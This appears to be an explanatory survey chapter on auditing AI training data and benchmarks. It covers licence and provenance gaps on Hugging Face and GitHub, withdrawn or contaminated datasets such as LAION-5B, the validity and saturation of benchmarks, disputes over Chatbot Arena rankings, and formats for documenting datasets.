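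| Website | No licence listed (%) | Same category as the audit (%) | More permissive than the audit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72 | 43 | 29 |
| Hugging Face | 69 | 35 | 27 |
| Papers With Code | 70 | 54 | 16 |

The annotators' search reduced the share of datasets without a licence to about 31%, so in most cases the information existed but was missing from the website.

The last column includes restricted datasets for which the website listed no licence, so not every dataset it counts was mislabelled. In the audit's detailed counts, Hugging Face listed 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use, and the annotators agreed on 176. They found no licence on the data for 164, and the other 122 were restricted to non-commercial or academic use. The usual cause seems to have been that a contributor mistook the licence on the code in a GitHub repository for a licence on the data.

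Some of the restrictions are debatable. The audit counted data generated with OpenAI's models as non-commercial because OpenAI's terms forbid using the models' output to build competing models, but those terms may not bind people who only download the data. The annotators also assumed that dataset creators held the rights they licensed, which the Books3 case shows is not always true.

### Permissive labels without the licence

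A licence label can be accurate even when the documents users need are missing. Permissive licences such as MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD-3-Clause allow nearly any use, but anyone who redistributes the work must pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether these documents exist.

They started with 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, linked them to the training datasets listed in their metadata, and searched GitHub for Python programs that load the models. After excluding models with no likes and programs with no stars, they had 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. In 28,724 of these, the dataset, model and application each had one of the three permissive licences. They counted an item as compliant if its files contained at least 90% of the licence text and a copyright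 notice that names a holder.

| Item | Number checked | Licence text (%) | Copyright notice (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9 | 76.4 | 74.2 |

Large organisations did no better. Only 7 of 462 datasets and models from fifteen prominent publishers passed.

The 74.2% figure for applications covers only their own documents. The researchers separately checked whether models and applications kept the notices from earlier in the chain, using only datasets and models that had complete documents. Models kept the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 cases (28%), and applications kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 (5.75%).

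Someone who uploads their own data and selects "MIT" from a list has made their wishes fairly clear, even without the full licence text, so the 97.7% figure does not mean that this share of permissively labelled datasets is illegal to use. The researchers argue, however, that reuse without the text and notices may fall outside the licence, which would leave ordinary copyright in force and expose users to lawsuits. Much of the difference between datasets and applications probably comes from how the websites are designed, since programmers on GitHub habitually add a licence file, while Hugging Face asks for a line of metadata. The loss of notices is harder to excuse, because an application that redistributes a model without its notice breaks a condition that courts have enforced for ordinary software.

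In July 2026 the same group, Jewitt, Li and colleagues, looked at chains with all kinds of licence and found that 62.3% of 232,270 chains included at least one item with no declared licence. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which appears in 1,656 applications, is labelled Apache-2.0, but nine of its 21 listed training datasets declare no licence and three have share-alike terms. Among chains in which every item had a licence, share-alike terms survived from dataset to application in 739 of 15,678 cases, or 4.7%. The code model StarCoder has a licence that prohibits certain harmful uses, but 314 of the 321 licensed applications built on it dropped that licence.

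Permissive licences, by contrast, survived in 95.1% of cases. Part of that is coincidence, since a developer who habitually picks MIT will match a permissive dataset without checking its licence. The "no declared licence" category also includes vague entries such as "other". The study puts ImageNet there, although ImageNet's terms allow only non-commercial research and education. Because the law on models is unsettled, a lost share-alike label is not necessarily a violation.

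### When nobody knows the source

Missing provenance can also hide worthless data. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that Alexander Gibson and Adrian Barnett of the Queensland University of Technology traced 124 published papers to two tables of patient data on Kaggle, a Google-owned site where anyone can upload a dataset. Neither table came with any record of who collected the data or where. Both contained thousands of duplicated patients and hardly any missing values, which is unlikely in real hospital records.

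Papers that used the stroke dataset gave conflicting origins for it, including clinics in Bangladesh and records from the consultancy McKinsey. One researcher defended his paper by citing 25 others that had used the same data. The journal retracted his paper in April 2026 because he and his co-authors could not say where the data came from. By then some groups had moved towards using models trained on the data on patients, and at least two models were available on public websites.

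Kaggle replied that it relies on uploaders to describe their data, and that synthetic data is legitimate for testing methods but not as medical evidence. The distinction is fair, but readers can apply it only if the dataset's page says the data is synthetic.

### Why withdrawn datasets stay in use

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examines what happens after a dataset turns out to be harmful and its creators take it down. The researchers read 946 papers that cited one of three collections of images of people, or something derived from one. Two of the collections were MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of faces, and DukeMTMC, video of people on Duke University's campus. Their creators withdrew both in April 2019, after critics objected to how the images had been gathered and how others used them.

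In a sample of about a fifth of the citing papers, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times in 2020, and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. Two file-sharing and archive sites still offered the original MS-Celeb-1M, and twenty GitHub repositories still offered face-recognition models trained on it. No original copy of DukeMTMC turned up, but two derivatives containing its images were still available. Researchers used one DukeMTMC derivative, a set of cropped pictures for recognising the same person on different cameras, much more often than the original.

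The withdrawals themselves made it less clear what people could do with the data. Microsoft told a reporter that it had removed the dataset "because the research challenge is over", which gave users no reason to stop using it. Microsoft also took down the website that contained the licence, so the text prohibiting redistribution disappeared while copies of the dataset remained.

That licence had allowed only non-commercial research. Of 21 repositories with models trained on the data, 3 repeated the restriction and 18 used licences that allow commercial use. Peng and colleagues also read 14 online discussions in which programmers asked whether this was legal. One person answered that almost everyone assumes data licences do not extend to models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Peng and colleagues note that this evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the later audits.

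Deleting a dataset completely would also cause a problem, since researchers need access to it to work out what systems still in use learned from it. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend clearer withdrawal notices and say conferences should check whether submitted papers use withdrawn data.

### The case of LAION-5B

LAION-5B lists the web addresses and captions of about 5.8 billion images from Common Crawl, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford searched it for images of child sexual abuse without looking at the pictures. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they mainly compared image fingerprints with child-protection organisations' databases. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008.

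LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it on 19 December. It then compared the fingerprints it had stored for its entries with over 16 million fingerprints of known abuse images and web addresses from two child-protection organisations, and with others from Stanford. The comparison identified 2,236 links. In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion entries (LAION, 2024, *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*).

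LAION calls 2,236 links an upper bound, and many of them were probably dead. But the bound covers only material that these organisations already knew about. The lists contain no fingerprint for an image that nobody has reported, and an exact fingerprint does not match a resized copy.

People with old copies can clean them by comparing their table with the new one and deleting any entries missing from the new one. Publishing such a comparison could have given criminals a list of illegal images, so LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries that its filters flagged as suspicious, which hide the few illegal links among them. The method works well, but LAION cannot make anyone use it.

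Cleaning the dataset also does not change models that developers had already trained on it. David Thiel, who led the Stanford research, praised the cleaned dataset and called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. An early version of Stable Diffusion that Stanford had singled out stayed on Hugging Face until the end of August 2024, more than eight months after the findings.

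A similar discovery followed in 2025 in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build detectors of sexual content. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 known or suspected abusive images of minors among them. The file-sharing site Academic Torrents, which had also kept MS-Celeb-1M available, had offered NudeNet since June 2019. The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used NudeNet or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 the classifier. The site has removed the images the centre identified, but that does not affect projects that rely on the trained classifier.

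### Can anyone trace data at web scale?

Makers of large datasets reply that nobody can trace billions of items. LAION says that a non-profit with limited resources can't fix everything on the public web, and a developer of CommonPool's download tool said it doesn't check each site's current robots.txt because doing so would be impractical. They have a point about individual owners, since no team could find the photographer behind every one of 12.8 billion images, let alone ask the people in them.

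Many useful checks take much less work. LAION's comparison covered its whole dataset without anyone opening an image. A robots.txt file applies to a whole website, so one file can cover many images. For one part of CommonPool, *How Do Data Owners Say No?* retrieved about 81,000 such files for 1.1 million images.

Tracing which datasets went into a model is easier still, provided the developer names them. Jewitt, Li and colleagues reconstructed their 232,270 chains largely with software. Programmers already have tools that list the licences of every component in a program, but none traces a dataset on Hugging Face through a model to an application on GitHub. The greater obstacle is that only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face name their training datasets in their metadata. The results of both audits therefore apply only to that minority, whose developers may be more or less careful than the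 rest.

Clear terms for just a few hundred old and popular datasets could remove much of the uncertainty. In the July study, a tenth of the datasets without a licence accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a declared licence used a dataset without one. The Data Provenance Initiative built a tool that lists the sources, creators and licences of a chosen mix of datasets, like a bibliography. The tool generates this list automatically from records that people compiled and checked by hand.

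Software that relies only on licence labels will repeat any errors in them. It would have reported Books3 as available under the MIT licence, and someone had to ask where the books came from to learn otherwise.

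## What does a single benchmark score leave out?

Users can learn little from a benchmark about the ability it is named after, even if its answers are correct, its questions are uncontaminated and its licence is clear. A score of 90% on a mathematics test does not show whether the model can reason about anything else, how well it handles typing errors, or how many versions the developer tried before publishing the best one. Benchmarks are more reliable for comparing two models than for measuring how good either one is, and even the ranking becomes unreliable when the top models have similar scores.

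### From an ability to a number

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe personality directly to check a test against it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Such a problem might ask how many pencils Tom has left if he buys three boxes of 12 and gives away seven. There are several steps between the ability and the published score, and each can go wrong.

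1. The claimed ability is mathematical reasoning in several steps. GSM8K's makers also called the problems useful for probing "informal reasoning ability", which is much broader.
2. The task is to solve word problems. This takes reading and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a model can plan the solution correctly and still fail because it multiplies wrongly. The makers gave their own model a calculator, but other testers may not, and then the scores are not comparable.
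3. The metric is an exact match with the final answer. A model that reaches 29 by faulty reasoning, or has memorised it, gets full marks. A model that makes one slip in the last line gets none.
4. The conclusion may go further than the problems do. Someone who reads a high score as evidence of logical reasoning in general is assuming that school mathematics stands for the rest.

Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be a generally valid test of school mathematics. They would add reworded versions of the questions, a rating of how much reading and how much reasoning each problem demands, and an analysis of the errors models make. Error analysis is a useful check on validity because, if most failures come from misreading the questions, the test is partly measuring reading.

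### How well do benchmark papers support their claims?

GSM8K is one of the better cases. To find out what is typical, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, screened out papers that did not introduce a suitable test of language models, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers cut these to 445. The reviewers then answered the same questions about each benchmark: how it defined the ability it tested, where the tasks came from, how it scored the answers and what evidence supported the claims.

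| Practice | Share of benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3 |
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2 |
| Offers evidence that the test measures the ability | 53.4 |
| Reuses items from an existing benchmark | 42.6 |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4 |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0 |

Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned abilities whose meaning researchers dispute, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The makers of 12.3% of the benchmarks chose all their items simply because they were easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part. The paper uses AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, to show how this can mislead. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle large numbers.

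The paper makes eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative items, and explain the limits of any reused data. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the claim that the test measures that ability. Each recommendation comes with a checklist. For example, if a test demands answers in a strict format, its makers should test separately whether models can produce that format.

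The review measures what papers report, so a benchmark with no reported justification may still be valid. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That agreement is only moderate, so small differences between the rates mean little. The 16% rate for statistics would still be low even if a good many papers had been miscoded. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences, and it does not test whether following the checklist produces better benchmarks.

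### Can a finite test measure general ability?

Researchers present some benchmarks as measures of something much wider than school mathematics. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that no dataset can support such a claim. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, with arbitrary rooms such as one for carrots. The paper's main examples are ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of English tests that researchers treated as a measure of language understanding.

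A benchmark score depends on what people chose to include. GLUE's makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped those with licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. That left eight or nine tasks, all about single sentences or pairs of sentences. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a database of English words built for another purpose.

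A single score also leaves out where the data came from. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Searching the web in Hindi would have produced very different pictures of a "wedding" or even of "spice". Once a field treats such a test as general, companies can use it to make large claims. In 2021 Microsoft said that beating the human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, "marks an important milestone toward general AI".

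Raji and colleagues do not think more datasets would solve the problem, because a larger collection would still be a specific selection. They propose benchmarks for concrete, clearly limited tasks and suggest other methods for studying broader abilities, including sets of questions aimed at known weaknesses, audits of results for different groups of people, and experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. They accept that benchmarks are useful and that GLUE can show whether a model's skill carries over from one GLUE task to another.

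Every measurement uses a finite sample, so finiteness is not by itself a flaw in a benchmark. A poll of 1,000 voters can estimate the views of millions because the pollster knows which population to draw from. GLUE's tasks are not a sample in that sense, because nobody has a list of all the tasks that make up language understanding. The usual margin of error accounts for the possibility of drawing different questions of the same kind, but not for the possibility of choosing different kinds of task.

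Psychologists have the same problem with abstract traits, and they deal with it by looking at correlations between tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this approach to AI. Several tests of mathematical reasoning should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The simplest mathematical version is the latent factor model, in which model i's score on test j, measured from the test's average, is

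xᵢⱼ = λⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

Here θᵢ is the model's underlying ability, λⱼ is how strongly the test score depends on that ability, and εᵢⱼ is everything else, including luck and skills that only this test requires. If θ estimated from a few tests also predicts results on other tests, then a finite set of questions measures something general.

Even when scores on different tests share a common factor, researchers can misidentify what that factor is. Large models trained on a lot of data tend to do better at most things, so tests of quite different abilities can correlate simply because size improves them all. The narrower version of the 2021 argument holds up well, because the way people chose GLUE's tasks and ImageNet's classes gives no reason to think that they represent language or vision as a whole. The strongest version, that no finite test could ever measure a general ability, goes too far.

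### HELM's grid of tasks and qualities

Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) tried to make such gaps visible. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or HELM, began with a list of what one might want to test and then marked which parts they had covered. Each row of their grid is a scenario, which combines a task, a type of text and a language, such as summarising news in English. Each column is a quality:

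- accuracy;
- calibration, or whether a model that is 70% confident is right 70% of the time;
- robustness to changes such as typing errors;
- fairness, for example when a text switches to another dialect;
- bias, such as stereotypes in the model's text;
- toxicity, or how often it produces offensive text;
- efficiency.

The grid of 16 core scenarios and seven qualities has 112 cells, of which the researchers could measure 98. They added 26 scenarios on narrower topics, such as disinformation and copyright, and ran 30 models from 12 organisations. The core scenarios were all in English, which the researchers acknowledged as a gap.

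Before HELM, the average model had published results on only 17.9% of the benchmark's core scenarios. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no tests in common. HELM raised average coverage to 96.0% and tested every model under the same conditions. The evaluation took about 12 billion tokens, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours for the others.

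A model's score can depend heavily on how the test presents the answers. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most sensible ending for a short description. When the researchers presented each ending separately, Meta's model OPT was right 79.1% of the time, one of the best results. When they listed the endings together, as in a multiple-choice exam, it scored 30.2%, close to guessing. Other models did best with other formats. Using one format for all models makes their scores comparable, but favours the models that do better with that format.

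Developers can make a model look better by choosing how to question it. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes how Google compared its Gemini Ultra with OpenAI's GPT-4 on the MMLU exam. Gemini scored 90.04% with a more elaborate method of questioning than the one used for GPT-4's score. With the ordinary method, Gemini scored 83.7%.

In some cases, the extra columns added useful information to accuracy. On NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA ranked third with 72.6%, but its score dropped to 38.9% when the researchers altered the text. Part of such a drop comes from stricter scoring, since the robustness score counts the worst result over several altered versions. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the three most accurate models were also the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned towards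 common prejudices. Across all scenarios, however, accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated. Accuracy alone was therefore mostly adequate for a rough ranking, but someone who relied on it to choose a model for a particular use could have missed a serious weakness.

### What became of HELM

A year later, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a lighter version of HELM for general capabilities. The group also built specialised leaderboards. For one of the later ones, *HELM Arabic* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), the group published every request and response so that outsiders could check the results. In June 2026 it added a correction about a bug in the first version.

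HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers will keep the software and existing leaderboards available but will add no new evaluations to the leaderboards. Some tests may stop working as companies withdraw models or change how programs connect to them. Someone has to rerun a broad evaluation each time a new model appears, and the maintainers write that they lack the capacity even to support research collaborations.

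No single grid seems to have replaced HELM, and developers choose their own tests. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Many newer tests have a model carry out a task instead of answering questions. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) cites several, including SWE-bench and tau-bench; in the latter, a model uses tools while dealing with a user. Such tests are closer to real work, but if each developer picks its own collection, coverage will again be uneven, which is the problem HELM was meant to fix.

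### How an overall score can change the winner

Readers want to know which model is best, so a grid of results is usually reduced to one number per model. HELM originally used the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each task, averaged over all tasks. This avoids adding up scores with different meanings, but each model's result then depends on which other models are in the comparison.

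Suppose models A and B take two tests, and later a weaker model C joins them.

| Model | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Mean win rate, A and B only | Mean win rate with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 75 | 60 | – | 0.25 |

When only models A and B are compared, A wins task 1 and B wins task 2, so they tie on mean win rate. Adding a third model, C, breaks the tie. On task 1, C places between them, so A beats both rivals (a win rate of 1) and B beats neither (0). On task 2, C comes last, so B beats both rivals (1) and A beats one of two (0.5). A's mean is now (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 and B's is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.50, so A leads although neither model's scores have changed. A developer could therefore gain a place by entering a weak model that, like C, beats a rival on one task but never beats the developer's main model.

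In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) analysed HELM's results for 37 models and found that removing a low-ranked model could change which one came first.

Perlitz and colleagues also tested how much the ranking depended on HELM's choice of scenarios. They drew 1,000 random sets from the 16 scenarios, allowing repeats, and recalculated the results for each. The top two models in a comparison switched places about 22% of the time. When they counted each of the 40 datasets behind the scenarios separately, instead of in groups, the figure fell to 14%. They conclude that in HELM "discussing the top model is pointless". This supports Raji and colleagues on a practical point, because even a carefully planned set of tasks did not reliably identify the best model overall.

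The number of questions mattered much less. Using a tenth of the examples in each scenario gave almost the same ranking as using all of them. A tester with a limited budget should therefore keep the variety of tasks and cut the number of questions per task, at least for a rough ranking. HELM later adopted a method based on this finding that can reduce the computing needed by a factor of up to 200.

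A plain average would have kept A and B tied at 75 whether or not C took part, but it treats a point on one test as worth the same as a point on the other. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff pointed out in 2012 that an accuracy of 80% may be fine for identifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. Perlitz and colleagues advise testers to keep scores for different abilities separate wherever they can.

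### When the top models can no longer be told apart

A benchmark reaches saturation when the best models score so close together, usually near the maximum, that it no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues measured this for 60 text benchmarks. They took the scores of the top five models, divided the gap between first and fifth by its standard error to get R, and computed an index

S = exp(−R²).

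The saturation index, S, is 1 if the gap is zero and about 0.02 if the gap is twice the standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were rated highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of these reached 0.9 or more.

The count depends heavily on the study's decision to replace the number of questions in each test with its square root, which is meant to keep a few enormous tests from dominating the analysis. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test with 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. By the usual formula, the standard error of the difference is 0.44 points, so the gap is 4.5 standard errors and the index is practically zero. If 100 replaces 10,000 in the formula, the standard error becomes 4.4 points, the index rises to 0.82, and the test counts as highly saturated.

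When the researchers used the full number of questions instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although the order from least to most saturated changed little. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated. The index also uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the maximum, so it can't be used to distinguish a nearly solved test from one where the models are all stuck at 30%.

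The researchers then looked for features that protect a benchmark from saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and test size were the two most consistent predictors in a model that combined all the features. Larger tests were less saturated, as one would expect, because the index's standard error shrinks as the number of questions grows. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but open-ended questions gave no more protection than multiple choice.

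Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with secret test questions were about as saturated as public ones, and they take this as a warning not to rely on secrecy. But they compared 56 public benchmarks with only four private ones. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for private benchmarks in general would run from about 7% to 93%. The data are therefore consistent with secrecy having no effect or a large benefit. There is still good reason to expect private tests to saturate, because models can get better at the task even if secrecy makes the answers harder to memorise.

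According to the study, saturation can be good news if the test is valid and models have mastered the task. It can also come from faulty questions, as it partly did with SWE-bench Verified. Either way, developers need a new test, and researchers now create and solve tests "with clockwork regularity", in the words of Quanta Magazine.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena lets visitors type in any request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings, taking into account the strength of each opponent. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the contests between them. Because visitors can ask new questions every day, the test can keep up with the models, and Arena became the best-known ranking of chatbots.

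Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that large companies had unfair advantages on Arena. Using data on about two million contests and 243 models, they found 27 unreleased Meta models there under other names between January and March 2025, shortly before Llama 4 was released, and 10 from Google. A company could test many versions and publish only the best score. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, as with the bird team's best of ten models.

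To see how large the effect was, the researchers entered the same model twice. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Their simulations suggested larger gains, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. In one passage the gain is about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another it is about 50 points from testing 20.

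LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions, and that the two scores for the identical model have overlapping margins of error. It estimates that picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

A rough calculation supports the operators on how much luck can raise a rating. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high. If that version collects another 3,000 votes after its release, the excess falls by half. The effect is larger with fewer votes. If the margins of about 21 points in the experiment with identical models are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of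 27 such entries would gain about 22 points. That is enough to pass several rivals, but far less than 100 points.

Luck is only part of the advantage. If the versions really differ, a company that tests 27 of them learns which one Arena's visitors prefer. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. It is a benefit only if visitors' votes are a good measure of quality in general, which is again a question of construct validity.

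Singh and colleagues tested a related worry by training a model on data from Arena. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the Arena and ArenaHard rankings, but a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for one trained specifically on Arena-style questions.

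Some of the disagreement over fairness comes from definitions. Arena says the researchers put the share of open models at only 8.8% when it is really 40.9%. The researchers report 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose weights are public, for a total of 38.6%. They also found that on some days a Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of contests, while models from Reka, a small company, never took part in more than 3.3%. Arena replies that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors better answers.

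Arena says its policy on private testing has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many versions as capacity allows. It also promised to state this explicitly in future, which suggests the earlier policy had not made it clear. The researchers found no private entries from academic groups.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Eight of the 13 researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the operators are defending their own product. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and limit each company to, say, three private versions at a time. The operators promised a milder rule. If a company tests more than ten versions in parallel, they will label its published score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes. This would remove much of the luck but not the advantage of knowing what voters like.

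### Moritz Hardt's case for benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a new book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's introduction to an October 2026 interview with him, Hardt thinks that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be repaired, and that they have driven progress despite their faults.

His best evidence is the ImageNot experiment, in which models kept their ranking even though their accuracies changed. A test can therefore identify the better design even if it fails as a measure of vision in general, as Raji and colleagues say ImageNet does. That may be enough for a researcher choosing between two methods, but a hospital that wants to know how many tumours a model will miss needs the error rate on its own patients, which a ranking doesn't provide.

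The case is weaker for today's leading language models. Some may have been trained on much more material like the test than others, and the gaps between their scores are often small enough to be due to chance.

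## What should the documentation of a dataset say?

Documentation should help people decide whether a dataset suits their purpose. It should cover who made the dataset and why, what it contains and leaves out, how its makers collected and labelled it, and which faults they know about. Researchers' main proposals largely agree on this, but differ in length and in whether they only describe a dataset or also score it. The European Union and California now require AI developers to publish some facts about their training data, but both require much less than the researchers propose.

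### Datasheets

In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the same for datasets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). Their datasheet has just over 50 questions in seven sections. They advise dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while there is still time to change the plan.

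The table gives a typical question from each section, in shortened form, with answers for an invented set of hospital X-rays.

| Section | Typical question | Answer for the X-ray set |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did the makers create the dataset? | To train programs that outline the part of a lung affected by pneumonia |
| Composition | Is it a sample, and does it represent the larger group? | 5,000 chest X-rays of adults with pneumonia; no healthy patients |
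| Collection process | What equipment or procedure produced the data? | One scanner in one hospital, 2021–2023 |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the makers keep the raw data? | Yes; the public copies are smaller and omit patients' names |
| Uses | Are there tasks it should not be used for? | Examining children |
| Distribution | Which licence or terms apply? | Non-commercial research only |
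| Maintenance | Who looks after it, and will they correct errors? | The radiology department, once a year |

Suppose a company wants to use this set to build a program that detects pneumonia. It also needs X-rays of healthy people, so it adds 5,000 from another hospital and splits the mixture at random into training and test sets. The pneumonia images all come from one scanner and the healthy ones from another. Scanners differ in brightness, contrast and the markings they leave in the corners, so a model can score almost 100% by recognising the scanner, without learning anything about lungs. The test set has the same flaw, so it can't reveal that the model's answers could be worthless in a clinic that uses a third scanner.

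A careful developer could learn of the problem from the answer about the scanner, then look for healthy patients' images from the same machine. The answer under "Uses" wouldn't help, because the makers thought only of children. Gebru and colleagues accept that makers cannot foresee every misuse, which is a good reason to record facts about equipment, dates and places even when nobody can say yet why they might matter.

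Gebru and colleagues revised the questions for about a year and tried them on product teams at two large American technology companies. An early version had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, but the teams tended to leave it blank, so the researchers spread its questions over the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about compliance with questions of fact. Dataset creators state, for example, whether the people in the data consented and what wording they agreed to, and others judge whether that satisfies the law.

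### Shorter and more specialised formats

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 for language datasets. A data statement describes, in particular, the people who produced the data, including those who labelled it. Suppose workers in London label messages from Atlanta as friendly or abusive. They may misread a joke in a dialect they don't speak, and a reader who knows only the number of workers per message would have no reason to suspect the mistake.

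Dataset nutrition labels, also from 2018, are named after the labels on food packaging. Google's Data Cards began as a lightweight version of the datasheet, which the company released with Open Images, a large collection of labelled photographs. Gebru and colleagues cite both as formats that record less. They expect dataset makers to write documentation only if it fits the way they already work, which will sometimes mean using a shorter form. A short form for the X-rays, however, might have had room for the number of images and the licence but not for the scanner.

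Software could fill in some answers, such as the number of images, and the RAI fields of the Croissant format make others machine-readable. But Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the whole datasheet, because they want the questions to make people think about what they are collecting.

### Does a complete datasheet mean good data?

Datasheets include a question about whether the dataset contains errors. "Some labels may be wrong" would be a true answer whether 1% or 20% of the labels were wrong. The main criticism in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) is that datasheets rely on open-ended questions with no standard for judging the answers, so a complete datasheet does not measure the quality of the data.

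The criticism is correct, though Gebru and colleagues had said much the same when they wrote that a datasheet is not meant to prove what a dataset contains or to demonstrate construct validity. Winata and colleagues also describe an early draft of the datasheet. Their summary includes the section on legal and ethical considerations, which Gebru and colleagues had removed, and omits the section on uses.

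Their alternative, DataRubrics, assesses the paper that introduces a dataset on ten points:

- whether people or machines produced the data;
- who labelled it, and with what expertise;
- whether it is new, translated or derived from other data;
- how fully the paper describes its creation;
- what role it plays in training or testing models;
- what instructions the annotators received;
- who checked the quality, and how;
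- which human languages it covers;
- which other languages it covers, such as notations for molecules;
- whether the code that built it is public.

For each point, a person or an AI model chooses one or more labels from a fixed list, gives a reason and cites the supporting passage. If people and machines both annotated a dataset, it can therefore get a label for each, which would not show up in the yes-or-no checklists that some conferences use.

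DataRubrics makes papers easier to compare, but it doesn't measure the quality of the data directly either, because assessors must rely strictly on the paper. If the paper on the X-rays reported that two radiologists had checked every label, it would get the same assessment whether the radiologists were right or wrong. *AI Data Development* (2025), which scores datasheets, has the same limit. It gives 1 for a clearly stated purpose, 0 for a vague one and −1 for none, so it rewards clear writing.

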